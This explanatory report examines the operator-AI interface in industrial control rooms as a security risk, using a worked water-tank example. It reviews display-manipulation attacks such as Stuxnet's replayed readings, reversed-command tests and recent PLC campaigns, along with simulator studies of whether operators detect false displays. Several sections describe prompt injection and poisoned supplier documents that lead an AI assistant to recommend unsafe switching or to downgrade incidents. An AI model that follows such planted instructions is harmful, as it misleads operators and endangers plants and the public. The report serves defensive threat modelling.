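# The human-AI interface as a security concern in industrial control rooms

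## What is the human-AI interface in a control room, and why treat it as a security concern?

In an industrial control room, a few people run a physical process that they mostly cannot see. Power stations, refineries, water works and electricity grids all depend on such rooms. Operators watch screens that represent pipes, boilers and power lines, and send commands through the same screens. Some of what appears there now comes from AI software known as AI decision support. It forecasts, ranks alarms, diagnoses faults and suggests what to do next, while an operator decides whether to follow its suggestions.

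The human-AI interface is everything that carries AI output to the operator and the operator's response to the plant. It includes displays, the wording of warnings, the confidence value beside a diagnosis and the button that approves an action. It matters for security because an attacker who changes what operators believe about the plant can get them to do the damage themselves, with valid logins and full authority. An AI system that is wrong can cause the same result without an attacker.

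### How a control room works

Suppose a water tank has a floor area of 20 square metres, holds 6 metres of water and overflows at 8. Water flows in at 120 cubic metres an hour and out at 100, so the tank gains 20 cubic metres an hour and the level rises 1 metre an hour. The operator has two hours to prevent an overflow.

A sensor in the tank converts the water level into an electrical signal. A controller, usually a small rugged computer, reads the signal and adjusts pumps and valves by fixed rules. Supervisory software collects and stores readings from many controllers and raises an alarm when one crosses a limit. The operator works through the human-machine interface (HMI), a set of screens and controls. *Human-Machine Interface (HMI)* (2023), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes its use for both monitoring the process in real time and adjusting the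 devices that run it. The same equipment therefore shows the operator the state of the plant and sends commands to it. When the operator sees the level rising and cuts the inflow to 100 cubic metres an hour, the command travels back down to the inlet valve.

Engineers call the whole system operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) of the office. They sort both with the Purdue model, which divides them into network levels. Level 0 holds the field devices, here the level sensor and the valve. Controllers sit at level 1, the supervisory software and HMI for one process at level 2, and site-wide systems, such as the database of past readings, at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Security engineers use the levels to decide where to put barriers, which are meant to stop a problem in the business networks from reaching equipment such as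 the valve.

### Where AI comes in

Operators have good reasons to want help. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that even regular weather can set off many alarms on the grid. The American Public Power Association quotes a white paper from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, which says that the job demands increasing attention and abstract reasoning, leading many to consider AI.

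AI decision support tools differ in how much of the operator's thinking they take over. Alarm ranking takes over the least, grouping alarms that share a cause and putting the likely cause at the top. Fault diagnosis goes further and identifies what is wrong with a pump or transformer. Forecasting tools predict where a reading is heading, and recommendation tools suggest how the operator should respond. Chat assistants, which run on large language models, answer questions in ordinary sentences and may do any of these jobs.

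The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint guide by security agencies from seven countries, places these uses on the Purdue model. Some controllers at level 1 already run small predictive models that spot anomalies. At level 2, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. Alarm ranking presumably belongs at this level too. Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators belong to level 3. Language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, where they work on data exported from the plant.

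That placement is a little too reassuring, because it records only where the software runs, and the AI's advice can reach beyond that. The agencies favour designs that push data out of the plant network without giving the AI a standing route back in. A one-way link stops network traffic from returning, but the AI's recommendations can still reach the plant through an operator who reads them on one screen and enters the commands on another.

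Forecasting and maintenance are by far the most common uses of AI at utilities. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities surveyed use AI to forecast demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and monitoring. In an April 2026 survey of executives at 60 US utilities, which T&D World's *Deloitte* summarises, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management were among the most mature uses. These figures count companies that use a tool somewhere, so they don't show how many operators have it in front of them during a shift.

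There is less evidence about AI closer to the operator's desk, and it comes from pilots and single cases. Honeywell (2025) announced a trial of an AI assistant with the oil company TotalEnergies at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. According to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, the system forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. That lead time is useful, but five events is a small sample, and an average over successful forecasts doesn't measure false alarms or missed events.

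The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, probably has the chat assistant that is furthest along. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* described the pilot as a tool that would flag odd maintenance requests and suggest next steps, leaving the final decision to operators. In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, a developer described a more modest tool that found the few relevant procedures among hundreds and made no predictions. The assistant is now in production. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that it reviews more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night, while a separate component monitors critical outages and alerts staff as conditions change. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that built the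 assistant, which is a reason to discount the report's praise somewhat but not to doubt that the assistant is in use.

Recommendations during live operation are at an earlier stage. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents them as able to help operators in critical moments. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for tools that would support operators in real time. Verdantix's *Market Insight* on grid operations finds that AI adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control.

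### Where the path can break

Each of the six links between the true water level and the valve can fail, either because of an attacker or by accident.

| Link | With an attacker | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Water to sensor | Tampering with the instrument | A float that sticks at 6 m |
| Sensor to supervisory software | False readings sent in place of real ones | A lost connection that leaves the last value on the screen |
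| Data to AI | Altered data, or prompt injection: planted text that a language model treats as an instruction | A model trained before the plant replaced its outlet pump |
| AI to display | A deleted warning or a rewritten recommendation | A correct warning, badly worded or three pages down |
| Display to operator | Suppressed alarms or changed alarm limits | One real alarm among a thousand |
| Operator to valve | A blocked or forged command | A jammed valve, or a click on the wrong tank |

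Suppose a tank's level reading freezes at 6 metres while the water keeps rising. The operator sees a steady level, but the water reaches 7 metres after an hour and is overflowing an hour later. If someone froze the reading on purpose, this is manipulation of view, an attack that makes the display show a false state of the process. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges while the screens showed normal operation, is the famous case. A blank screen would be loss of view, which the operator would at least notice.

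An AI forecast does not help here if it takes the frozen level as its input. It will predict no overflow, and the operator will then have two reassuring displays based on the same wrong reading. The two flow meters would help, because they show 120 in and 100 out, and the tank's level can't stay steady with those flows. But the meters count as an independent indication only if their readings do not pass through the same sensors, network or software as the main display.

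The problem can also start with the AI, even when every sensor is correct. For example, the assistant might recommend closing the outlet for maintenance because it retrieved a procedure for a different tank. With the outlet closed, the tank gains 120 cubic metres an hour and the water rises 6 metres an hour, which shortens the two hours to 20 minutes.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, hypothetical version of this. A grid company uses a vendor's assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier advisories. An adversary corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, tired of alarms and short of time, accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. The case shows how an attack could begin in a supplier's document store and end at a circuit breaker, with the operator's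 own approval as the last step.

### Attack and failure, security and safety

Security engineers call the points where an adversary can influence a system its attack surface. The failure surface is the equivalent for problems that arise without an adversary. The table suggests that the two overlap almost completely at the interface, and an operator looking at a reading frozen at 6 metres can't tell whether an attack or a fault caused it.

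A stuck float and a faulty outflow meter are both rare, and they are very unlikely to occur in the same hour with readings that agree. An attacker can cause this deliberately by freezing the level reading at 6 metres and making the outflow meter read 120, which removes the contradiction that would have warned the operator. A plant that calculates its risk by multiplying the probabilities of independent faults will therefore get the wrong answer for a deliberate attack.

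Not every bad recommendation is an attack. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires a feasible path for the adversary under stated assumptions, an observable change in the AI-driven system's behavior, and a violated objective of the operation. The wrong-tank procedure meets that standard if someone planted it, but if a clerk misfiled it, the resulting flood is a failure rather than an attack.

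Safety and security also need to be distinguished, since plants often have different departments for each. CISA and its partner agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety, the protection of people and equipment from physical harm, and "security" to refer to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A mechanical float switch that shuts the inlet at 7.5 metres is a safety device, and it works whether the false reading on the screen came from sabotage or corrosion. A password on the HMI is a security measure. The human-AI interface involves both, because bad information there can cause physical harm, such as a flood.

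### What "first-class" treatment would mean

Treating the interface as a first-class security concern means giving it its own threat model, requirements, tests, owner and incident procedure. At present, it mostly inherits whatever the network and the control system have.

The threat model can follow the approach in *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), which starts from the claim that human oversight of AI is itself a new attack surface. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, map the data flows among users, the AI system, the overseers, the overseers' software, their managers and an outside advisory board, and mark each boundary where one party holds more power than the next. They then list what needs protecting and go through STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats. For the tank, those threats include someone logging in as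 the operator (spoofing), altering the level reading (tampering), erasing the record of who opened the valve (repudiation), copying the plant's data (information disclosure), knocking out the operator's software (denial of service), and an AI system gaining the power to override the operator's command (elevation of privilege).

Ditz and colleagues' model usefully extends the list of things to protect beyond passwords and data to include four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must understand the system and the effects of intervening, have the power to intervene, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. Because the operator's understanding is on the list, an attack that only confuses the operator counts as a breach, even if every server keeps running. The model is abstract, though, and Ditz and colleagues leave each organisation to fill in the detail.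 A control room would have to add the physical process, which the model lacks.

A requirement would be checkable, for example that the screen shows the age of every level reading, or that the operator can reach a second measurement within a minute. A test would put a false procedure among the assistant's documents and count how often operators close the outlet. Choosing an owner is more political. In a vendor survey, Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), 43% of utilities named divided IT and OT ownership as a major obstacle to adopting AI. Ownership of an assistant that runs on business servers, reads plant data and appears on an operator's desk can easily end up split between IT and OT.

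The incident procedure would settle who may switch the assistant off, how the shift works without it, and which records are kept. Few utilities seem ready for the record-keeping. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did.

This approach differs from two older ways of thinking about operators. One treats them as a source of error to be engineered away. Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of power and utility companies would have "AI-driven operators" in control rooms by 2027, which would lower the risk of human error but increase security vulnerabilities. The other treats the operator as the final safeguard and assumes that the safeguard works. In Khuhro's report, a panel was asked how to catch events that a model misses, and part of the answer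 was to keep humans in the loop as a second line of defence. That may well be sound, but it is a claim about how operators perform, and it needs evidence. An operator who has final authority over the inlet valve but sees a display frozen at 6 metres will not act. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want human review tested as a security control before anyone relies on it.

### Should network security come first?

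Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, thinks industrial organisations should monitor their networks before adding AI. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, argues that adversaries are already inside industrial networks whose owners do not monitor them, and that AI will make those networks harder to understand. He reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive visibility of their operational technology (OT) detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. An engineer quoted in Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology* makes a more modest recommendation, to repair missing data feeds and incomplete equipment inventories before adding AI.

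This argument has considerable merit. A plant that can't list its devices can't map the data flows for a threat model, and an intruder who controls the HMI doesn't need to manipulate the AI's advice. But the ransomware figures are weaker support than they look, because companies that pay for good monitoring (which Dragos sells) are probably better prepared in other ways.

The reply is that ordinary security is necessary but not enough. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give the example of an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intruders. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident. This happens without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server, and a monitoring system would record only the assistant fetching a document, which is its job. Network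 security also cannot help with the problems in the table's column without an attacker, where a model is out of date or a warning is badly worded.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lee also tells companies to document where they depend on AI, keep the ability to run without it, and collect the data needed to find the cause of an incident, all of which are parts of an incident procedure for the interface. They still disagree about what engineers should work on next, and the answer depends on the plant. Where there is no equipment inventory and no AI on the operators' screens, Lee's order of priorities is surely right. But the California grid operator already has an assistant in production, and a control room in that position can't wait until work on the network is finished to address the interface.

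## How have attackers deceived operators through their displays?

Attacks on operators' displays are older than AI in the control room, and most are either manipulation of view or loss of view. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) warns that false information may lead operators to issue commands that damage the plant. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) describes a loss that lasts until someone goes to the equipment and restarts it or runs it by hand. MITRE's *Denial of View* covers temporary losses, which end when the interference stops.

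An attacker can manipulate the view by replaying normal readings, inventing a fault or reversing the operator's commands. The table applies these methods, and loss of view, to the tank from the previous section, which is two hours from overflowing.

| Attack | What the operator sees | What the tank does | Why it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed readings | The level moving slightly around 6 m, as it did earlier in the day | Overflows after two hours | Nothing on the screen calls for action |
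| Invented fault | The level dropping fast, as if a pipe had burst | Overflows 20 minutes after the operator shuts the outlet to save water | The operator follows the right procedure for a fault that doesn't exist |
| Reversed command | The inlet closed, as ordered, and the level falling | Keeps filling, because the valve received an order to open | The screen confirms that the operator's action worked |
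| Blanked or defaced screen | A slogan, or nothing | Carries on, or stops if the attacker also erased the controller's program | The operator knows something is wrong but can't see what the water is doing |

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, which used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that enrich uranium gas. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a detailed analysis of the code, showed that the malware carried out two separate attacks. The earlier one played recorded normal readings to the operators, while the later one changed the speed of the centrifuges without replaying any readings. The usual account merges the two and describes the malware as doing both at the same time.

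The earlier attack raised the gas pressure in Iran's centrifuges. The centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a special protection system. It isolated failing machines while the rest kept running, and vented the excess pressure that resulted. When conditions in the plant were right, the malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings inside the controller and replayed them in a loop to the plant's own control program, the alarm software and the control room screens. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out. Separate pressure controllers ran the relief valves, which should then have opened. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that those controllers treated any pressure as normal.

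The later attack, from 2009, was much simpler. It raised the centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it spent 50 minutes slowing them almost to a stop and speeding them up again. During these runs the malware suspended the normal control program, which also updates the speed values in the controller's memory. Any screen displaying those values would therefore have shown the last speeds from before the attack. Because rotor speed should be constant, a frozen number would have looked right. Langner could not establish whether anyone at Natanz had these speeds on a screen.

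Freezing a reading is enough if its value never changes in normal operation. But the level in a tank moves a little all the time, so a perfectly still 6 metres might make an operator suspicious. Replaying earlier readings preserves these small movements.

The operators' experience of the plant probably helped the attackers as much as the false readings did. The protection system's screen showed isolated centrifuges as grey dots, which were common at Natanz. Langner thinks the attackers kept the damage low on purpose, so that Iranian engineers would blame their own machines. Noise was the one sign the malware could not hide. Experienced staff in the hall could have heard a group of 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

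It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. They had expected fewer to break, even though these machines could fail at a rate of 10% a year, and considered both Stuxnet and bad manufacturing as possible causes. Iran's president admitted to software problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic agency said that staff had caught the virus before it did harm. The code is good evidence of how the attackers meant to deceive the operators, but not of how many of the 1,000 centrifuges they broke.

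### Getting the operator to cause the blackout

Stuxnet gave operators no reason to act. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (Kleinmann, Amichay et al., 2017) describes a test of a false display that prompts the operator to do something harmful. The team included engineers from the Israel Electric Corporation and worked in the company's test laboratory. A real HMI ran 11 real controllers, each operating a switch on or between two simulated power lines. The two switches that joined the lines normally stayed open. The researchers' software intercepted and rewrote messages between the HMI and the controllers.

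In the first test, the software replaced the current and voltage readings from six controllers with zeros, once for 18 seconds and once for 14. The line was working normally, but on the screen it appeared to have lost power. An operator seeing this would typically disconnect the line from its substation and feed it from the other line instead. That is the correct response to a real fault, but here it would have been unnecessary, costly and possibly harmful.

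The second test began with the same false fault and then reversed the operator's commands. About 35 seconds in, the operator ordered a switch to open, and the software changed the order to "close". The readings on the screen shifted, as if the repair were having some effect. Fifteen seconds later the operator ordered the switch to close, meaning to restore power, but the controller received an order to open, and the line went dead. The HMI showed normal current everywhere, so nothing on the screen gave the operator a reason to reverse the command.

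Utilities can buy software that looks for anomalies in a control network. Some products monitor the traffic, some check the form and order of commands, and some compare readings with the physics of the process. Kleinmann and colleagues argue that all of them would miss these two attacks, because the messages kept their usual size and timing, the commands were ones that operators really send, and the readings matched a fault that the system was built to handle. A detector might well report a problem with the line, but the operator already believes there is one, and the report would not show whether a fallen tree or an attacker caused it.

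This is a strong argument, but the paper does not report testing any detectors against the attacks. The researchers also assumed an attacker who had already got between the HMI and the controllers, and they concede that standard intrusion detection could spot how their tool got there. A detector near the controllers would also see a variant that changed only the HMI's requests and left the replies alone. The evidence about operators is weaker still, because the paper says that the attacks fooled "the operator" without saying how many people took part or what they knew beforehand. The tests therefore show that an operator who follows correct procedure with a false display can cause a blackout, but measuring how often the attacks would fool trained operators requires simulator studies.

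Kleinmann and colleagues think the only real countermeasure is for each message to carry a cryptographic code that reveals tampering. This would stop their own attack, but not Stuxnet, which changed the readings inside the controller before sending them. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) similarly point out in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* that a compromised sensor can correctly sign a false reading.

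Malware outside the laboratory can also invent faults, though more crudely. According to MITRE, Industroyer, which attacks power grid equipment, can falsely report values as out of limits. This misleads operators about the state of protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when something goes wrong.

### Blank and defaced screens

Hiding a display takes much less skill than falsifying it. In November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, began breaking into Israeli-made Unitronics controllers, small units with a built-in screen. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a joint advisory by the FBI and other American, Israeli, Canadian and British agencies, counts at least 75 compromised devices in the United States, including at least 34 in water and wastewater. The devices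 were connected to the internet with a default password or no password.

Operators saw a message beginning "You have been hacked, down with Israel" instead of their readings. The attackers also did less visible but more serious damage by replacing the program that ran each device with one that had no inputs or outputs, so the device could no longer do its job. They then renamed the devices and changed their settings, which kept the owners from connecting remotely to repair them.

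No operator could mistake such a screen for normal operation, which limits the harm. At the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the attackers hit a station that regulates pressure for two townships. CBS News' *Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa hacked by Iranian-backed cyber group* (2023) reported that an alarm went off at once, that the authority took the system out of service, and that there was no known risk to the water supply. Malikussaid and Sutiyo call the campaign "devastatingly effective" and write of the operator's "helplessness and terror", but they cite no evidence from operators. The group's own account is also unreliable, as the FBI notes that several of its claims of attacks on Israeli infrastructure were false.

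Operators can also lose control while their displays remain accurate. Malikussaid and Sutiyo describe the 2015 attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors, whose operators were locked out of their systems and watched the attackers move cursors to open breakers. More than 230,000 customers lost power.

MITRE lists nine examples of loss of view, including malware and campaigns. Its entry for manipulation of view, last revised in April 2025, lists only Stuxnet and Industroyer. One reason must be that manipulation takes more effort. Changing a password will cut off an operator's view, whereas a convincing false display requires knowledge of the industrial process. Langner concluded that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on a working copy of the centrifuge system, filled with real uranium gas. The other reason is that people notice a blank screen and report it. A successful false display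 may be recorded as an equipment failure, so two is probably an undercount.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, says the attackers damaged the controllers linking the farms to the grid companies and wiped some of the HMI computers at the farms. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and this large-scale loss of view had no confirmed effect on the power supply.

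An attack the same morning did have a physical effect on a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) found that the attackers had stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored the plant quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

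Staff at this plant misunderstood the attack even though nobody had falsified their screens. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the company assumed that one of them had made a mistake. Recovery work began at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until after 10. Resetting the controllers got the plant running sooner but deleted their logs. The company reported the event only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day.

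Some statements about the Polish attacks go further than the evidence. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying that the attacks made public in January had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. But CERT Polska said in its January report that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. At a larger heat plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, security software blocked the attackers' attempt to wipe the computers. The minister may have meant what the attackers could have done with more luck. The Record also reports that these attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, but that the attribution did not cover the smaller plant.

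The best recent evidence of falsified displays is the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory issued in April and updated in July. It describes attackers who reached controllers over the internet in the water, energy and local government sectors and manipulated the data on operators' displays. They also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning the operator. At one site, the altered program overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits but left later steps of the process working. For the tank, that would mean deleting the high-level alarm and the controller's automatic shut-off while the pumps ran as usual.

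This resembles Stuxnet's approach, but access was far easier. The agencies confirm that the campaign disrupted operations and caused financial loss in a few cases. They do not say what false values the operators saw or whether anyone acted on them, and they report no injuries or wrecked equipment. There is some doubt about who did it. MITRE attributes the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, but the FBI and its partners say only that the attackers were affiliated with Iran and that the group had done similar things before.

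Another wave began on 27 July 2026. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), water utilities in at least seven states reported attacks within days. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, and utilities could no longer monitor their equipment or, in some cases, control it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, according to state officials, the attacks targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota.

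The physical effects of these attacks included loss of water pressure and flooding. These can't all be blamed on blank screens, since some of the controllers ran equipment as well as monitoring it. How badly a utility was affected depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual operation. The FBI and EPA also warn that low pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, but they report no case of it. The US government had not verified that Iran was responsible when Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine published *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities* (2026), though the spring campaign had made Iran an obvious suspect.

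### Has anyone attacked through an AI adviser?

No publicly confirmed incident has involved an attack through an operator's AI adviser. The attackers in Poland and the United States got in through exposed devices and weak or default passwords, and Stuxnet probably arrived on contractors' laptops and USB sticks. Attackers have little reason to try anything harder while those routes stay open and few control rooms have an AI adviser to attack. Such an attack may have happened and passed for an ordinary mistake, as the one on the Polish heat plant nearly did, but none of the incident reports suggests this.

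An AI adviser could make the older attacks worse without being their target. When the tank's displayed level was frozen, a forecast based on the false reading only failed to warn the operator. In the false fault attack by Kleinmann and colleagues, an adviser would presumably diagnose a dead line and recommend the switching that the attacker wanted. Attackers need different methods to corrupt the adviser itself.

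## Do operators notice when their displays are false?

In simulator studies, operators often notice that something is wrong with their displays but rarely suspect an attack. Most assume that an instrument has failed. They may still respond correctly, because the right response to a broken sensor is often also right for a falsified one. The mistake becomes dangerous when the response depends on the false reading.

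Evidence from control rooms is limited. The main studies tested two nuclear operators, five air traffic controllers and another eight nuclear operators. Larger experiments come from cockpits and ships' bridges, where people also rely on instruments but can sometimes check them by looking out the window.

### One crew at a simulated reactor

In *Enhancing Power Plant Safety through Coupling Plant Simulators to Cyber Digital Architecture* (2018), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, asked whether nuclear operators would recognise false indications and whether they would keep the plant safe. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes the pilot experiment, held in a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory. The crew was two licensed operators. One supervised, choosing the procedures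 and calling out the steps, while the other checked the readings and worked the controls. They had 60 years of experience between them and completed ten scenarios over three days, according to slides with the same title (Adams, 2019).

The researchers used two accidents in which a reactor loses the water that cools its core. In the first, two valves that should stay closed opened over 20 seconds and stuck, letting water at full reactor pressure into pipework not built for it. In the second, a relief valve stuck open, as one did at Three Mile Island in 1979. The crew faced each accident once with true readings and twice with "false-normal" readings that hid signs of the failure. Unrelated malfunctions between these runs kept the operators from learning the pattern.

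The core had enough cooling in every run. The researchers had expected false readings to make the plant less safe, but the readings did not have that effect. However, automatic protection systems also acted during the accidents, in some cases before the operators did. There was no run in which nobody touched the controls, so we cannot tell how much the crew contributed to keeping the core cooled.

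The operators noticed some of the deception. When they discussed the runs afterwards, before anyone had told them the purpose, they said that the indicators had not been right in a few scenarios, and they joked that one scenario could be a cyberattack. They may have had a hint, since the researchers had asked them to treat every indicator as digital. The researchers later recommended changing the recruitment material so that future crews would arrive with no expectations about the experiment.

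The crew also rated their workload after each run, and the ratings did not differ significantly between true and false displays. With only one crew, a difference would have had to be huge to be significant. The order of the runs weakens the comparison further. The runs with true readings all came on the first day, when the operators were struggling to find the right panels, which probably raised their workload in the runs that were supposed to be easy. They also spent that day trying to diagnose each problem, then decided this was unrealistic and just followed the procedures. This change came at about the same time as the researchers began falsifying the displays, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

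The pilot used two operators, while a normal shift has at least three in the control room and typically a crew of five. The pair said the work was very difficult with only two people, and they had no colleague out in the plant to report what the equipment was really doing. Adams and colleagues think a larger crew might have had more attention for the readings that didn't fit. If so, a real crew would detect false displays better than the pilot suggests.

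### Why operators suspect a fault first

Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) runs a simulated nuclear control room at Halden. *Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot in which an attack raised the steam pressure in the turbine system while a script froze the pressure readings. The operator knew how the reactor normally behaved and could tell that something was wrong, but did not consider an attack. Similarly, the flow meters on the water tank would reveal that its level reading was frozen.

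IFE then ran an online table-top exercise with five licensed air traffic controllers from Avinor, Norway's air navigation service provider. *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) describes its four scenarios. The first was a warm-up with normal traffic. In the second, a radar failed in an unrelated sector and one aircraft transmitted inaccurate data. In the third, three aircraft had clearly wrong altitudes on their labels, and two targets seemed to be on a collision course. The controllers suspected an attack only in the fourth scenario, in which aircraft jumped back to earlier positions, one aircraft appeared twice, and the radar display showed a message and picture from the intruders.

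This result is discouraging, because a message from the intruders hardly needs detecting. Nystad attributes it to the controllers having no experience of cyber incidents to compare it with. The design of the experiment is a reason for caution, however. Simensen, Toppe and Jørgensen (2023) explain in *Lessons learned from performing cyber-security research on critical infrastructures* that the controllers looked at a series of still pictures and put questions to people playing the pilots. An aircraft that jumps backwards might be easier to spot on a live screen, or easier to miss in heavy traffic. The signs also grew stranger with each scenario, so either the last set of oddities or the accumulation may have made the controllers suspicious.

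IFE also interviewed 20 nuclear operators and operational managers from four crews in the United States and Sweden. All the crews said they would question and investigate an abnormal indication, and three said they would first assume a technical failure. Some named signs that would change their minds, such as several failures in unrelated systems or a mouse pointer moving by itself, but an attacker who only freezes one reading would produce neither of these.

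It is sensible for operators to suspect a faulty instrument first, because instruments fail far more often than anyone attacks them. Operators also may not have time to consider an attack. *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid* (2016), based on interviews and observation, found that grid dispatchers must react too quickly to check an incident for signs of a cyberattack in their initial response. Mariners interviewed for a Georgia Tech (2026) report had a similar problem. They described satellite positions that were wrong or dropped out, and it could be hard to tell whether the equipment had failed or someone was interfering with it. Many of their ships had no clear procedure for this, so they would have to improvise.

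Experience helps people react faster to false displays more than it helps them identify the cause. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) showed 30 student pilots false speeds, distances and headings. The most advanced students responded after 42 seconds on average, and the beginners after 52. The advanced group also kept better control of the aircraft and was more ready to radio for help. Yet all 30 appeared to blame a failed instrument at first, and students at every level showed little awareness that someone might be falsifying the data. The study tested only students, and a single analyst judged their reactions. The false data was also easier to detect than it would be in a careful attack, because the researchers could not falsify the moving map. In one scenario, a pilot who compared the map with the other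 screen could see the aircraft drifting off its route.

### Does it help to warn operators?

In the last of the IFE experiments, eight nuclear operators each worked alone through four scenarios, with faults that could have been technical or malicious. Before the third and fourth runs, the researchers warned them of a possible cyber incident. The warning made no significant difference to the operators' ratings of their own workload, confidence or understanding of the situation.

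That finding is limited because the ratings record how the operators felt about a run, not what they suspected. Three of the eight raised a cyber concern, four times in all, for example when a pump would not start. All four occasions came after the warning. The warning may have made them suspicious, or they may have become suspicious anyway after two runs full of odd failures. IFE varied the order of the scenarios between operators to even out differences in difficulty, but the warning always came in the second half, so the results can't separate these two explanations.

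A larger and later study suggests the opposite. In *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026), 61 certificated seafarers took a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait while researchers falsified its satellite position. Beforehand, one group had a briefing on cyberattacks and the other had a routine one. The group briefed on cyberattacks reported more suspicion and noticed odd behaviour in their devices more often. Eye tracking showed that they relied less on the main electronic display and checked it more against other sources. They also performed better overall, and a higher proportion made a safe passage.

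The seafarers' study is the better evidence on this question because it had a separate control group and measured what happened to the ship as well as how people felt. A warning can probably help, at least for a short time. But every participant sailed only once and faced an attack on that voyage, so the experiment could not show whether the briefed seafarers would also have distrusted a display that was working properly, or whether the effect would last until an attack two years after the briefing.

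Operators who suspect an attack may also distrust correct information. When researchers told the operator in IFE's first pilot study about a possible cyberattack, the operator began to doubt other information in the control room, some of it presumably correct. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, observed effects of such doubt when they gave 30 airline pilots false alerts in a simulator. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not what form the attacks would take or when they would come.

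A false warning that the ground was too close made 20 of the 30 pilots break off their first landing. Only one of those 20 broke off the second, and 12 pilots in all eventually switched the warning system off. Repeated false alerts about nearby aircraft had a similar effect. Most pilots reduced that system's alert level after obeying four or five alerts on average, and 11 of the 30 eventually switched it off. Switching the systems off was reasonable, since the alerts were false and distracting, but it left the aircraft without protection against a real hillside or another aircraft. An attacker who can't suppress the tank's high-level alarm could perhaps get the same result by setting it off ten times a night until the operator silences it.

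### Keeping a plant safe without a diagnosis

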